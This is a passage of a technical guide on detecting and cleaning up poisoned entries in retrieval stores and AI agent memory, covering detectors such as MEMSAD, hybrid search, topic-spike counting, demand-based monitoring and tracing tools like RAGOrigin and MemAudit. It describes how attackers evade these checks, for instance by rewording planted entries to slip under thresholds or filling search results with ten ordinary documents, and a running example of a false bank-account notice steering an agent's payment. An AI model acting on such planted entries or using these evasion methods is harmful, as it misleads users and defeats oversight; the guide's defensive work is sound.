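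A more direct defence is to compute every embedding from its text. Li and colleagues' attack creates the vectors first and attaches text to them afterwards, so running that text through the encoder would produce different vectors. They agree that re-embedding a store removes the attack, but think it takes too much computation to do often. New entries are normally embedded from their text anyway, so an operator only has to refuse ready-made vectors. Computing an embedding took 26 milliseconds on Pathak and Sharma's laptop, so a million entries would take just over seven hours. For a much larger dataset that comes with embeddings, an operator can check a random sample by recomputing it. If 1% of the vectors are planted, a sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

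### MEMSAD

MEMSAD, which Gowda published in May 2026, is meant to catch entries aimed at particular queries as well as hubs. Such an entry has to be close to the queries it targets, and MEMSAD treats that closeness as the warning sign. It keeps a list of recent queries and scores each new entry against them:

score = ½ × (highest similarity to any recent query) + ½ × (average similarity to all recent queries)

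It rejects the entry if

score > mean + κ × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from the scores of a sample of harmless entries, 50 in the main tests. The operator chooses κ (kappa), and a higher value means fewer alarms. Gowda mostly used κ = 2. With that value, if harmless entries score 0.36 on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.36 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.46.

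Gowda proves that an attacker can't gradually shift an embedding away from the alarm without also making it harder to retrieve. The proof is easiest to follow for a simpler score that uses only the highest similarity. Call that similarity R, and let the alarm D be any smooth function g that rises with R:

∇D = g′(R) × ∇R, with g′(R) > 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity increases fastest. This direction is the same for the alarm and the similarity to the query, so any small change to the embedding that lowers the alarm also lowers the similarity. Conversely, if an alarm doesn't always rise with similarity, an attacker has some way to raise an entry's rank while staying below the threshold.

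The guarantee covers a targeted query only if that query is in the recent list, and a user working with the attacker can fill the list with misleading queries. The score MEMSAD actually uses includes the average similarity, for which Gowda needs a further assumption. An entry can also lose some similarity and still be in the top k.

Gowda found that attackers can evade MEMSAD by replacing a few words in an entry with synonyms. This moves the embedding in small jumps and changes the similarity by only 0.01 to 0.02, which can be enough to get the entry just under the threshold while it keeps its place in the search results. In Gowda's test, 80% to 100% of reworded entries escaped detection, with no loss in retrieval. Elsewhere in the paper, MEMSAD still catches 80% of MINJA's reworded entries and all of AgentPoison's, so it is uncertain how much rewording weakens detection. Adding a check on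 letter patterns raised detection of reworded InjecMEM entries from 0% to 40%.

Detection was modest even without rewording. In the main test, MEMSAD caught 40% of MINJA's entries and 20% of InjecMEM's. It caught all of AgentPoison's entries if the recent queries included the attack's trigger phrase, but none otherwise. An operator wouldn't normally know the phrase in advance, and by the time it appears in users' queries, the entry is probably already in the store.

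The paper's abstract reports that a combination of defences achieved perfect detection with no false alarms. One of these defences puts a hidden statistical mark in every legitimate entry and rejects anything unmarked, and it gave perfect results by itself in simulation. Gowda warns that it fails silently when an agent saves its own memories, because those entries bypass the control that adds and checks marks.

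### Useful entries are also close to queries

The main objection to MEMSAD is that people store information because they expect someone to ask for it. The invoice example makes this concrete. Suppose a recent query asked how to pay Harlow, the other recent queries were about different things, and the threshold is 0.46 as before:

| New entry | Highest similarity | Average similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
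| False notice, account ends in 9026 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Harlow's contract, account ends in 4471 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Last payment to Harlow, sent to 4471 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

MEMSAD would reject all three. Raising the threshold to 0.54 would separate them here, but only because the notice happens to match the query slightly better.

Gowda's tests are weak evidence of how often this would happen, because the 1,000 harmless entries were synthetic reminders, calendar events, preferences and similar items, and Gowda didn't choose them to answer the targeted queries. A second test included 82 real encyclopaedia passages among synthetic filler. The planted entries were also easy to recognise. When GPT-4o-mini was simply asked whether each entry was legitimate, it made no mistakes, which Gowda attributes to openly command-like wording in the planted text.

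The false positive rate was zero in the main test, but it depended heavily on which queries Gowda used to set the threshold:

| Queries used to set the threshold | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|
| Same subjects as the store | 9% to 14% |
| Half on the same subjects | 37% |
| Random | 95% |
| Different subjects | 97% |

MEMSAD's score is therefore more useful for deciding which entries to review first than for rejecting them automatically. Flagging only entries with both a high score and an untrusted source label would catch the false notice and let the contract through.

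### How the subject of a store affects detection

In *Semantic Chameleon* (March 2026), Thornton planted pairs of documents in two collections: 67,941 posts from a security forum and 96,561 Wikipedia articles. The first document of each pair looked mostly harmless and linked ordinary subjects to the second, which contained the harmful instructions. Thornton then compared four ways of detecting them. These are the best F1 scores:

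| Check | Wikipedia | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Distance from the centre | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Clustering of documents retrieved together | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Share of retrievals from sensitive queries | 0.632 | 0.171 |

The first three checks did 13 to 62 times better on Wikipedia. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" stand out in an encyclopaedia, but security professionals use them every day. Planted text about security may therefore be hardest to spot in an organisation's most sensitive store.

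The last check worked best on both collections. It counts how often a document comes up for sensitive queries and for ordinary ones, since a planted document should appear mainly for sensitive queries. This normally requires records of past searches, but an operator could instead run a prepared set of both kinds of query before admitting an entry. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the check found only 17% of planted documents in the security forum. The comparison used nine attacks per collection, so the scores are rough, but the explanation for the difference is convincing.

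### Combining keyword and embedding search

Thornton's main recommendation is to change the search itself. A keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Thornton scales both kinds of score to between 0 and 1 and combines them:

combined score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score

Embedding search alone returned both planted documents in the top five in 38% of 50 attacks on the security forum. The combined search never did with α at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, because the attacker had tuned the documents to the encoder and they shared too few words with the query.

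When the attacker tuned the documents for both kinds of search, the combined search returned both documents every time. Thornton counts an attack as an overall success only if the documents also stay out of the results for most ordinary queries. By that measure, these attacks succeeded 20% of the time at α = 0.7 and 44% at α = 0.3, compared with 6% for the original attacks on embedding search alone. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the newer tests used a sample of 2,000 documents, which gave the planted ones less competition. The results still cast doubt on Thornton's advice to keep α at 0.5 or below, since 0.7 stopped the original attack just as well and the adapted one succeeded less often at that setting.

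Combined search is a sensible defence against text that someone has tuned only to an encoder. It does little against a plainly written falsehood, because a false notice about Harlow's account will contain the words "Harlow" and "account" anyway. Combining the searches by adding their scores makes it harder for a record to be retrieved on the basis of one search alone, as the planted records in MemoryGraft could be. Thornton didn't measure how the change affects the quality of ordinary results, so an operator should test that first.

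### Setting and renewing a baseline

All these checks compare a new entry with a baseline for what is normal, and the results above show how much that baseline varies with the encoder, the subject and the queries. An operator can set one up as follows.

1. Start with a separate baseline for each store. Choose a random sample of entries whose origin someone has checked, and don't use that sample to test the detector. When scoring an entry that is already in the store, leave it out of the comparison, as Pathak and Sharma did, so that it doesn't compete with itself.
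2. Split the baseline by source if each source has enough entries. Emails and contracts differ in wording and length, so a single perplexity limit will suit neither. In a sample of 5,000 entries, a threshold that flags 1% rests on 50 examples. In a sample of 100, it rests on one, and the store-wide baseline is safer.
3. Split by topic for checks on words and distances, which depend on the subject. Keep the hub threshold store-wide unless a test shows that splitting helps. In Pathak and Sharma's tests, thresholds per topic added nothing, and with one encoder they flagged 33% of harmless overviews.
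4. Take reference queries from real use, and add some for important subjects that users rarely ask about. Limit how many can come from one user. With about half of the available queries, Pathak and Sharma's hub rates had a correlation of 0.77 with a full count, which rose to 0.92 with 8,000 queries.
5. Use the median and MAD, or a percentile of the checked sample, so that a few planted entries can't shift the threshold much.
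6. Store the baseline outside the retrieval store and update it slowly. Otherwise an attacker can add many slightly unusual entries until a very unusual one looks normal. Admit new entries to the baseline only after someone has checked their origin, and compare each new threshold with the old one before using it.
7. Recalculate everything after changing the encoder or the way software cuts up documents. With one of the six encoders Gowda tested, MEMSAD's usual threshold flagged 9% to 14% of harmless entries, while for the other five the figure was zero.

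How far back the recent queries should go depends on how quickly users' interests change. A short list gives an unreliable average, and a long one includes outdated queries. Gowda derives the best length, up to a constant factor:

length ∝ (σ / Δ)^(2/3)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores and Δ is how much the typical score drifts with each step. If the drift becomes eight times as fast, the list should be a quarter as long. The formula assumes slow, steady drift, so a sudden change of subject calls for a new baseline. Until that is ready, the old baseline may flag many genuine entries on the new subject and could still miss a coordinated group of planted entries if each looks normal by itself.

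## Telling a poisoning campaign from a real rise in a topic

A coordinated group of planted entries can still cause a topic spike, which is a sudden rise in new entries on one topic compared with its usual rate. If a document base usually gains four entries a day about paper suppliers and one day gains thirty, someone should find out why. Most spikes have innocent causes, such as a merger or product launch that many people write about at once, so detecting a spike is much easier than explaining it.

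### Measuring a topic spike

1. Define the topics from old entries. Run a clustering program on entries whose origin someone has checked, and save each cluster's centre.
2. Assign each new entry to the topic with the nearest centre. If no centre is close, put the entry in a separate pool for new subjects.
3. Count the new entries on each topic per day or week, by the store's own clock.
4. Compare each count with the topic's usual level over several months, allowing for trends and seasons.
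5. Count the sources too, so that one colleague uploading an old archive doesn't look like a crowd.

In *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, Grofsky (2025) tested a similar procedure on 12 weeks of invented security logs, in which three topics changed on a known schedule. The program clustered each week's entries separately, matched the clusters to those of the week before, and labelled topics as growing, drifting or shrinking. Its average F1 over the three labels was only 0.08.

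The low score came mostly from comparing each week with the previous one, because a topic that rises and stays high differs from the week before only once. Comparing each topic with its own longer-term level raised the score to 0.49, while a different clustering method raised it only to 0.10. The longer comparison scored 0.96 when Grofsky used each entry's true topic instead of a cluster, so clustering errors still lower the score. Saving fixed cluster centres may reduce those errors, but Grofsky didn't test that. The scores are based on just 16 labelled cases.

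### How surprising a count is

The simplest model, the Poisson distribution, assumes that entries arrive independently at a steady rate. If λ is the expected number per day, the probability of exactly n entries is

P(n) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!

With λ = 4, the probability of 15 or more entries in a day is about one in 50,000. An operator who watches 200 topics and investigates every count of 15 or more would expect about one false alarm every 250 days.

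The true alarm rate is far higher because entries don't arrive independently. One announcement can produce a press release, a dozen news reports and a week of emails. Disease surveillance has the same problem. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) uses weekly laboratory counts for more than 2,000 kinds of infection in England and Wales, and its models allow the counts to vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution.

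Suppose the variance of the daily count is three times its mean, rather than equal to it as in a Poisson distribution. Under the negative binomial distribution, a standard model for such counts, the probability of 15 or more entries is about 0.014. That is nearly 700 times the Poisson probability, and the operator with 200 topics would get almost three false alarms a day. The threshold would have to rise from 15 to 33 to make false alarms as rare as they would be under the Poisson model.

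Enki and colleagues rank alarms by an exceedance score, which an operator can borrow:

exceedance = (count − expected count) / (threshold − expected count)

The threshold is set so that chance alone pushes the count above it about 0.5% of the time. In the example, the expected count is 4 and the threshold is 17, so 15 entries score (15 − 4)/(17 − 4) = 0.85 and raise no alarm, while 30 entries score (30 − 4)/(17 − 4) = 2 and do. The expected count is estimated from the previous five years, allowing for a trend and a seasonal pattern. Past outbreaks get less weight so that they don't make the next one look normal.

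A better statistical model removes only the alarms that come from chance. A health agency wants an alarm when there is a real outbreak, but for someone guarding a document store against poisoning, an alarm set off by a real product launch is still false, however well the model fits.

### Kleinberg's burst detection

Daily counts can also split one event across two days. The classical solution is to analyse the gaps between arrivals, as Kleinberg (2002) did in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*. Simple rules based on short gaps tend to produce many brief, spurious bursts and split long ones. Kleinberg's method instead assumes that the stream is always in one of several states, each with its own arrival rate, and penalises moves to faster states. It then finds the sequence of states that best balances fit to the observed gaps against these penalties.

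A version with two states shows the arithmetic. Let the normal state have a rate of r entries a day and the burst state a rate of s × r. For a gap of x days, the burst state explains the gap better than the normal state by

gain = ln s − (s − 1) × r × x

With r = 4 and s = 2, a one-hour gap gains 0.53 and a six-hour gap loses 0.31. In the method's default setting, the penalty for entering the burst state is ln n, where n is the number of gaps in the record. For 100 days at four entries a day, that is ln 400, or about 6. It takes twelve one-hour gaps in a row to outweigh this penalty. Once a burst has begun, a single six-hour pause doesn't end it, because the loss is much smaller than the penalty for starting again.

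Kleinberg designed the method to organise a large personal email archive. The archive included more than a thousand messages about grant proposals, which came in bursts as particular proposals were planned and written, so the bursts all reflected real activity. The method detects only when a topic became more active, and the operator still has to find out who caused the increase.

### What to check after a spike

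Online shops faced this problem earlier, with product reviews. Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection* that a burst of reviews may follow a successful television commercial or a spam attack. They assume that the reviews in a burst are either mostly genuine or mostly spam, so they examine the reviewers as a group. Warning signs include few verified purchases, similar wording across a reviewer's reviews, and accounts that post mainly during bursts. In a document base, the nearest equivalent of a verified purchase is a record that the company has dealt with the source before.

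The number and age of the sources are therefore a good first check. Twenty accounts opened last week should count for less than three suppliers with years of invoices. But a real news story also begins with few reliable sources. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes how breaking news creates a short period when many people are asking about an event but little trustworthy material exists. After a mass shooting in Texas in 2017, false claims about the attacker were online before any official information.

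Guerra and colleagues created 56 topics with little reliable content, published one page on each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Their pages appeared in 31% of the answers, or 42% when they excluded the least visible websites. Only about 27% of the answers that used or cited a page included a warning. The most visible pages were on old, established domains. Attackers can buy such domains, though they cost more, so a source's age doesn't prove that it is trustworthy.

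Near-identical wording is the next thing to look for, although it mainly catches careless attackers. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, compared groups of six near-copies with groups of six passages that made the same false claim in different words:

| Measure | Limit | Near-copies caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
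|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words in common | 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Embedding similarity | 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |

The last column counts pairs, and a spike contains many of them. Fifteen honest entries form 105 pairs, and about two of those pairs would look suspicious at a limit of 0.95. An operator should therefore look for a group in which most pairs are too similar. Rewording also made the attack more effective. When a model received six planted passages, two correct ones and two others, it gave the attacker's answer 4% of the time if the planted passages were near-copies and 23% of the time if they were reworded.

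A poisoning campaign also has to promote the attacker's claim, so its entries usually share that claim. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which finds the words in each retrieved passage that most influence the model's answer and raises an alarm if the same ones recur across passages. In a balanced setting, it caught 88% of poisoned result sets and usually identified the attacker's answer too. It also raised an alarm for 13% of ordinary honest results, and for 39% when several honest passages supported the same answer. The 39% figure comes from only 17 questions, but the reason for it is clear, since true claims get repeated too. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, found the same overlap between poisoned and honest results when they looked for coordinated groups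 within one query's results.

The shared claim is most useful as something to verify. If fifteen new entries all give Harlow Paper's account as ending in 9026, a person can check all fifteen with one phone call. When the claim is this easy to check, a false alarm from TRACE takes little time to resolve.

Someone also has to decide whether entries should be searchable while they are being checked. Xu and colleagues, who studied stores that take in new entries continuously, let entries appear in searches at once but hid any whose check had not finished by a deadline. When checks were running late, this cut the median number of times a search returned poisoned entries from 34 to 7. Hiding every entry until it passed would have avoided this exposure, but genuine entries would have taken about six seconds to appear instead of three milliseconds. Those checks were automatic, whereas a person may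 need a day, so it makes sense to hold back only the entries on the topic that has spiked.

The last factor is who has been asking about the topic, which matters most for campaigns too small to cause a spike.

### Ten ordinary documents

In *Coverage Is Not Containment* (August 2026), Pathak and Sharma attacked the hub gate they had proposed two months earlier. The gate rejects hubs, which are entries that too many reference queries would retrieve. An attacker who cares about only one query doesn't need a hub, and can plant several entries that are each relevant to that query and almost nothing else.

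The store again held 100,000 documents, and each search returned ten. Pathak and Sharma chose target queries and planted ten ordinary, fluent documents for each. All ten passed the gate and filled the search results. A filter for unnatural text caught none of them. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, then repeated the planted claim for 88% of the targets and never did so without the attack.

The 88% may not generalise. The planted claim was a meaningless code, so the model had no prior knowledge to contradict it, and poisoned documents filled all ten places, which left no honest passage for comparison. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small model by 2026 standards. The retrieval result is more general, because the number of documents an attacker needs depends on how many places there are to fill. Ten would still be enough in a much larger store, provided it held no more material close to the target query.

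Ten documents are also too few for the spike detector to flag. If they all arrived in one day on a topic that normally gets four a day, the total would be 14, which is below even the Poisson threshold of 15. Spread over ten days, they would raise the daily count from four to five.

Pathak and Sharma then let the defence check new documents as a group. One added check flagged new documents that were too similar to each other, and another flagged those that the same reference queries would retrieve. Together they stopped the simplest attack, but an attacker who adapted to them still took 4.5 of the ten places on average. Tightening the thresholds didn't help until the checks flagged every honest upload on a single topic. On a second store, of general web pages, the attacker kept 7.8 places, and between 7.6 and 9.3 with five different encoders.

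Large stores often divide their entries among several machines. If each machine checks only its own arrivals and receives just one of the ten documents, none of them can detect the group. The operator needs to run the group checks on the combined stream.

### Why checks on new entries have a limit

Consider what these checks have to work with. They receive the embeddings of a batch of new documents and a fixed list of reference queries. A campaign is a group of similar documents on a subject that the reference queries barely cover. An honest upload about a new niche product is the same thing. If both kinds of batch look alike, no calculation can sort them, and Pathak and Sharma state this as an inequality:

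recall − false positive rate ≤ TV(campaign, honest upload)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently a campaign and an honest upload generate batches. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible batches, between the probability that a campaign produces a batch in the set and the probability that an honest upload does. TV is 0 if the two processes are equally likely to produce any given batch, and 1 if they never produce the same batch.

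The reason is short. Any check amounts to a set of batches that it flags. Its recall is the probability that a campaign's batch falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the same probability for an honest upload. Their difference can't exceed the largest difference there is. Here is an invented case in which the check can distinguish three kinds of batch:

| Kind of batch | Campaign | Honest niche upload |
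|---|---|---|
| Very similar documents | 30% | 27% |
| Fairly similar documents | 50% | 50% |
| Loosely related documents | 20% | 23% |

The distance is 0.03. A check that flags the top row has a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of 27%. At a false positive rate of 1%, no check could have a recall above 4%.

To estimate how far apart attacks and honest niche uploads really are, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of batches, using every measurement they could derive from the embeddings and reference queries. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on a mixed stream of honest uploads, the classifier caught 4.2% of the attacks and flagged 3.8% of the honest niche uploads, so it could hardly tell the two apart.

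Those legitimate niche uploads were partly artificial, because the researchers took real groups of documents on one topic and moved their embeddings to the thinly covered regions where an attack has to be placed. The same classifier perfectly separated attacks from real documents left in their original positions, including those on niche topics. Pathak and Sharma reply that the classifier was only detecting location, and that a legitimate upload on a new subject could fall in the same region. This is a fair point for a store that regularly adds new subjects, but in one whose subjects rarely change, a batch in such a region might still be worth checking.

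The inequality holds for any two processes, so the paper's conclusion depends on the claim that the distance is close to zero. The gap a classifier achieves is only a lower bound on that distance, so one classifier's failure doesn't prove that a better one would fail too. The paper's experiments are strong evidence against this family of checks, but they don't prove that every such check must fail.

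The result also covers less than the paper's title and abstract suggest. It applies to checks that use embeddings and reference queries, not to checks of source labels, arrival times or whether the claim matches the supplier register. Adding such information can't reduce the distance and may increase it greatly. For example, an operator who knows that all ten documents came from one new account can use that fact to separate them, but the classifier didn't have it.

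### A detector that uses demand

Demand means the queries that real users make on a topic. When a new subject is genuinely of interest, people soon ask about it in many different ways. A campaign aimed at one query attracts that query and little else. Nobody can measure this when the documents arrive, so Pathak and Sharma's second detector works on searches instead. It combines two measurements:

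- Recency is the share of a query's results that entered the store within a recent period.
- Concentration reflects how few different queries retrieve the same group of new entries.

A query is suspicious if new entries dominate its results and hardly any other query retrieves them. Some invented figures show how this works:

| New group of entries | Share of the query's top ten | Different queries that retrieve it |
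|---|---|---|
| Ten notices that Harlow has a new bank account | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Reports on a recall of office printers | 8 of 10 | 40 |
| Terms and price lists from a new supplier | 9 of 10 | 2 |

The detector should flag the notices but not the recall. The new supplier is harder to classify because its documents are genuine, but only one person in purchasing has needed them so far.

Pathak and Sharma tested the detector by attacking 300 target queries and adding 300 honest uploads on new topics. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught every attack, whereas the classifier had caught 4.2%. It also passed 714 harmless queries whose results included the honest uploads. If those queries were spread evenly, each upload appeared in the results of only two or three, so the margin between an attack and an honest upload may have been narrow. The result is impressive, but it comes from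 one simulated set of queries and from attackers who weren't trying to avoid this detector.

Pathak and Sharma describe a monitor that periodically reviews recent searches, so the first person to ask the target question could receive the planted answer before the monitor runs. For payments and other serious actions, the operator could run the check after each search, before the model receives the results.

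The store might also be able to measure demand without exposing anyone to a suspicious group of documents, by keeping the group hidden and recording which incoming queries would have retrieved it. If the topic is genuine, a variety of queries should have matched the group after a week. Pathak and Sharma didn't test this method, and it would delay honest material on subjects that few people ask about.

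### Where demand misleads

Pathak and Sharma call their detector unfinished and name several weaknesses. A campaign on a popular topic can be hard to distinguish from real demand for that topic, although it then competes with more genuine entries and may win only some of the places. An attacker can also spread a campaign over several queries that people really ask. A slow campaign may outlast the recency period, so its entries no longer count as new. An attacker who can use the system may also send artificial queries to make the planted entries appear to be in demand.

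Real people can also create misleading demand for a topic. Guerra and colleagues describe how attackers spread an unfamiliar term, for example in a parents' forum, and urge readers to look it up. The resulting queries come from real users with ordinary accounts, so a filter for automated traffic would let them through.

Some of these gaps have partial remedies. Counting different users instead of queries makes demand harder to fake, especially if new accounts count for less. For slow campaigns, Thornton suggests watching for old entries that have never been retrieved and suddenly become popular, but does not test the idea. Each remedy produces its own false alarms. For example, a tax guide may go unretrieved for eleven months and then be retrieved every day.

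Query records also go out of date. *Coverage Is Not Redundancy* (2026) examines admission checks that rely on a sample of past queries. When a new topic emerges, even a planted hub can score almost zero because no query in the sample concerns it.

An agent's own searches also make demand harder to measure. If an incoming email makes the agent look up the sender's bank details, the sender has caused that query. A record of demand should therefore separate tasks that users started from those that outside messages or timers triggered.

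### A private memory with one user

The methods described so far assume a store with many writers and many readers. An assistant's memory of one person has neither, so most of these methods don't work on it.

Counting new entries fails because the numbers are too small. Suppose a topic normally gets one new memory every ten days. The Poisson probability of two in one day is about 0.005, but with 50 such topics it would happen by chance roughly every four days. Counting also can't detect a planted memory that is the only one of its kind, as the false notice about Harlow was.

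Demand is just as hard to measure. If the user asks about a supplier once a month on average, there is a 37% chance that a given month passes without a query, even though the topic is real. The chance of no queries falls to 5% only over a three-month period. Counting different users doesn't help because there is only one. A genuine preference may also matter for only one task a year.

Recency is a poor warning sign here too. *AgentIR* (2026) found that for three kinds of question in LongMemEval, the question set that Karunanidhi used, the relevant session was typically within the most recent 20% to 27% of the conversation history. People ask about what they have just been discussing, so a detector that flagged new memories would flag many of the ones they need.

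An alternative is to estimate how much each retrieved memory changes the agent's behaviour, as *DriftGuard* (2026) does, instead of looking for suspicious content. In the invoice example, the agent could plan the payment once with the notice and once without it. The account number would change from 4471 to 9026, which identifies the notice as the entry to check. This method requires no record of other queries.

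Leaving out each of 15 memories in turn means repeating the task 15 times, so an operator might do it only for untrusted entries and only before serious actions. If two entries make the same false claim, removing one changes nothing because the other still supports it, so entries that agree should be left out together. A genuine change of bank would alter the payment just as much as a false one. The method finds the memories that affect an action, but the operator has to use the source label or a phone call to establish whether they are true.

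A company that runs assistants for many people could also count how many accounts stored nearly the same recommendation in the same week, and through which channel. This could reveal a campaign that reaches thousands of private memories without causing a spike in any one of them. The links behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, for example, carried the same request to everyone who clicked. A popular new product would also raise the count, but its users would probably describe it in their own words. Because counting requires comparing people's private memories, the provider would need to limit it to material from outside sources and keep analysts from seeing the text.

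## Quarantining, tracing and removing poisoned entries

By the time an alarm goes off, the agent may already have acted on the suspect entry or copied its claim elsewhere. Deleting the entry at once would destroy evidence, and the alarm may be false. A safer procedure is to hide first and delete later:

1. Hide the entry from every search, but keep its text and source label. If the agent loads its memory at the start of each session, take the entry out of that file too, and end any running session whose context may contain it.
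2. Stop further writes from the entry's source, and hold back anything from it that is waiting to enter the store.
3. List the searches that returned the entry and the answers and actions that followed. Someone may need to recall a payment or warn a user, so do this before the rest of the clean-up.
4. Find the summaries, memories and saved procedures that derive from the entry, and hide them as well.
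5. Delete each derived entry, or rebuild it from material that nobody suspects.
6. Repeat the affected tasks in new sessions to check that the behaviour has gone.

In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu and colleagues recommend hiding the narrowest set of entries that the evidence supports. They compared three scopes in a simulated incident, and all three removed every planted entry. Collateral removal of harmless entries was about 83% when they hid everything from the source, 43% when they hid the import batch, and zero when they hid only the affected entries and the entries derived from them. Sometimes the evidence calls for a wider scope. If an attacker has stolen a supplier's password, for example, hiding one email is too narrow, because everything sent from that account is suspect.

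The operator should also check that hidden entries no longer appear in search results. When Xu and colleagues hid entries using a filter inside the search index of a small vector database, 29% to 48% of searches made immediately after the change still returned them. No searches did when the software instead checked each result against a separate list.

### Logs to keep before an incident

| Log | What it lets the operator find |
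|---|---|
| Identifiers of the entries each search returned, with the query, user and time | Everyone and every task the entry reached |
| Each tool call, with its arguments and session | Actions to check or reverse |
| The time of each write or change, by the store's own clock | When the poisoning began, and which snapshots are older |
| Source labels | Other entries from the same source or batch |
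| Lineage: identifiers of everything in the context when the agent wrote an entry | Summaries and procedures that may derive from a bad entry |

A planted entry may take effect weeks after the agent stored it, so the logs need to last at least as long as the entries. The agent shouldn't be able to search or edit the logs. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) found that deleting a memory in Mem0 copies its old text into a history table. That text may help an investigator, but it would be dangerous if the agent could retrieve it.

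If a store has no lineage records, comparing snapshots from before and after a session shows which entries the session created or rewrote. Yang and colleagues used this method to identify the first poisoned entries in their benchmark. *MemMark* (2026) addresses cases where the logs can't be trusted either. It embeds a secret pattern in the choices a memory system makes when updating entries, so the memory itself retains some evidence of origin.

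### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

The first sign of poisoning is often a wrong answer or payment, and the operator doesn't yet know which entry caused it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which starts from a question and the wrong answer a user reported.

1. Retrieve the top five texts for the question.
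2. For each text, ask a language model whether it pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. Set aside the texts it flags and search again, until five texts have passed.

In tests with three attacks and three question sets, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones it examined. After the tracing, the operator can ask the original question again. If the answer is still wrong, the researchers conclude that poisoning didn't cause it, but the tracing may have missed a planted text.

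In *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), many of the same researchers later tested RAGForensics on four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. On two question sets, it missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts, because instructions in those texts misled the model judging them. Their replacement, RAGOrigin, relies on measurements instead of a model's judgement.

RAGOrigin first decides how far down the search results to look. It divides the ranked texts into groups of five and has the model answer the question from each group in turn. It stops when the share of groups producing the wrong answer falls to half. If planted texts fill the first two groups, for example, it stops after four groups, with twenty candidates. This finds planted texts that ranked just too low to be retrieved and would otherwise move up into the retrieved results once the operator removed the others.

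RAGOrigin then gives each candidate three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from the text, and how likely that model is to give the wrong answer after reading it. It puts the scores on a common scale, averages them and splits the candidates into two clusters. It flags the cluster with the higher average.

Across nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless candidates and missed fewer than 1% of planted texts. It examines only a few dozen candidates per incident, so a 3% error rate means wrongly flagging about one harmless text. Removing the flagged texts reduced attack success to 1% or less. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors.

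However, the clustering always flags something, even if nobody has planted anything. The researchers suggest first asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the mistake probably comes from its training. This check recognised 97% of such cases, but it wouldn't recognise errors caused by genuine but outdated documents. An attacker could also report a correct answer as wrong to get genuine documents removed, so the researchers recommend that a person check each report. Hiding documents before deleting them makes mistakes easy to reverse.

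### Tracing a bad action in agent memory

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, take the with-and-without comparison suggested earlier for one-user memories and apply it to actions that have already done harm. They score each retrieved memory:

influence = harm in the original run − harm in the run without the memory

Harm is 1 if the agent does what the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. In the invoice example, the false notice has an influence of 1 and the contract 0. These repeat runs need simulated tools, or the agent might make real payments.

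Planted memories that agree can mask one another, so MemAudit supplements its influence score with a contradiction score, which is high for a memory that contradicts others on the same subject. It weights influence at 0.6 and contradiction at 0.4, then removes the memories with the highest combined scores.

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on records planted by MINJA. With GPT-4o, it reduced attack success from 70% to 0% on a question-answering agent and from 83.3% to 0% on a shopping agent. Using influence alone reduced attack success only to 32% and 48.3%, respectively. When the influence weight was changed from 0.6 to 0.4, 34% of attacks on the question-answering agent still succeeded, and at 0.8, 29% did. An operator wouldn't know the best weight in advance.

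The method also stops working when too much of the memory is poisoned. In the main test, planted records made up 20% of the question-answering agent's memory and 15% of the shopping agent's. At about 25%, attacks still succeeded after the clean-up 60% of the time against the question-answering agent and 86.7% of the time against the shopping agent, because the planted records supported each other and no longer looked unusual. For such cases, Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier state of the memory.

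### What a deleted web page can leave behind

Finding the original entry isn't enough if the agent has already used it to write others. Suppose an agent saves a web page containing a false claim about Harlow Paper, and the store later holds these entries:

| Entry | Text | Written | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Web page: Harlow now confirms new bank details by email, so there is no need to phone | 2 March | None |
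| 102 | Session summary: Harlow confirms bank details by email | 2 March | 101, Harlow's contract |
| 140 | Monthly summary: suppliers confirm bank details by email | 31 March | 102, notes on other suppliers |
| 155 | Saved procedure for new accounts: find the supplier's email, then pay | 3 April | 140, the user's request |

On 10 April someone deletes the web page. The agent still pays new accounts without phoning, because the saved procedure leaves out the call. Searching the store for the page's address finds nothing, and searching for "Harlow" finds only the first summary. Following the parent links from 101 finds both summaries and the procedure.

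The operator should rebuild the oldest derived entry first. Software can rewrite entry 102 from the contract alone, then entry 140 from the new 102 and the other notes. If it started with 140, it would copy the false claim from the old 102. The procedure has no clean version, so someone has to rewrite it to include the phone call.

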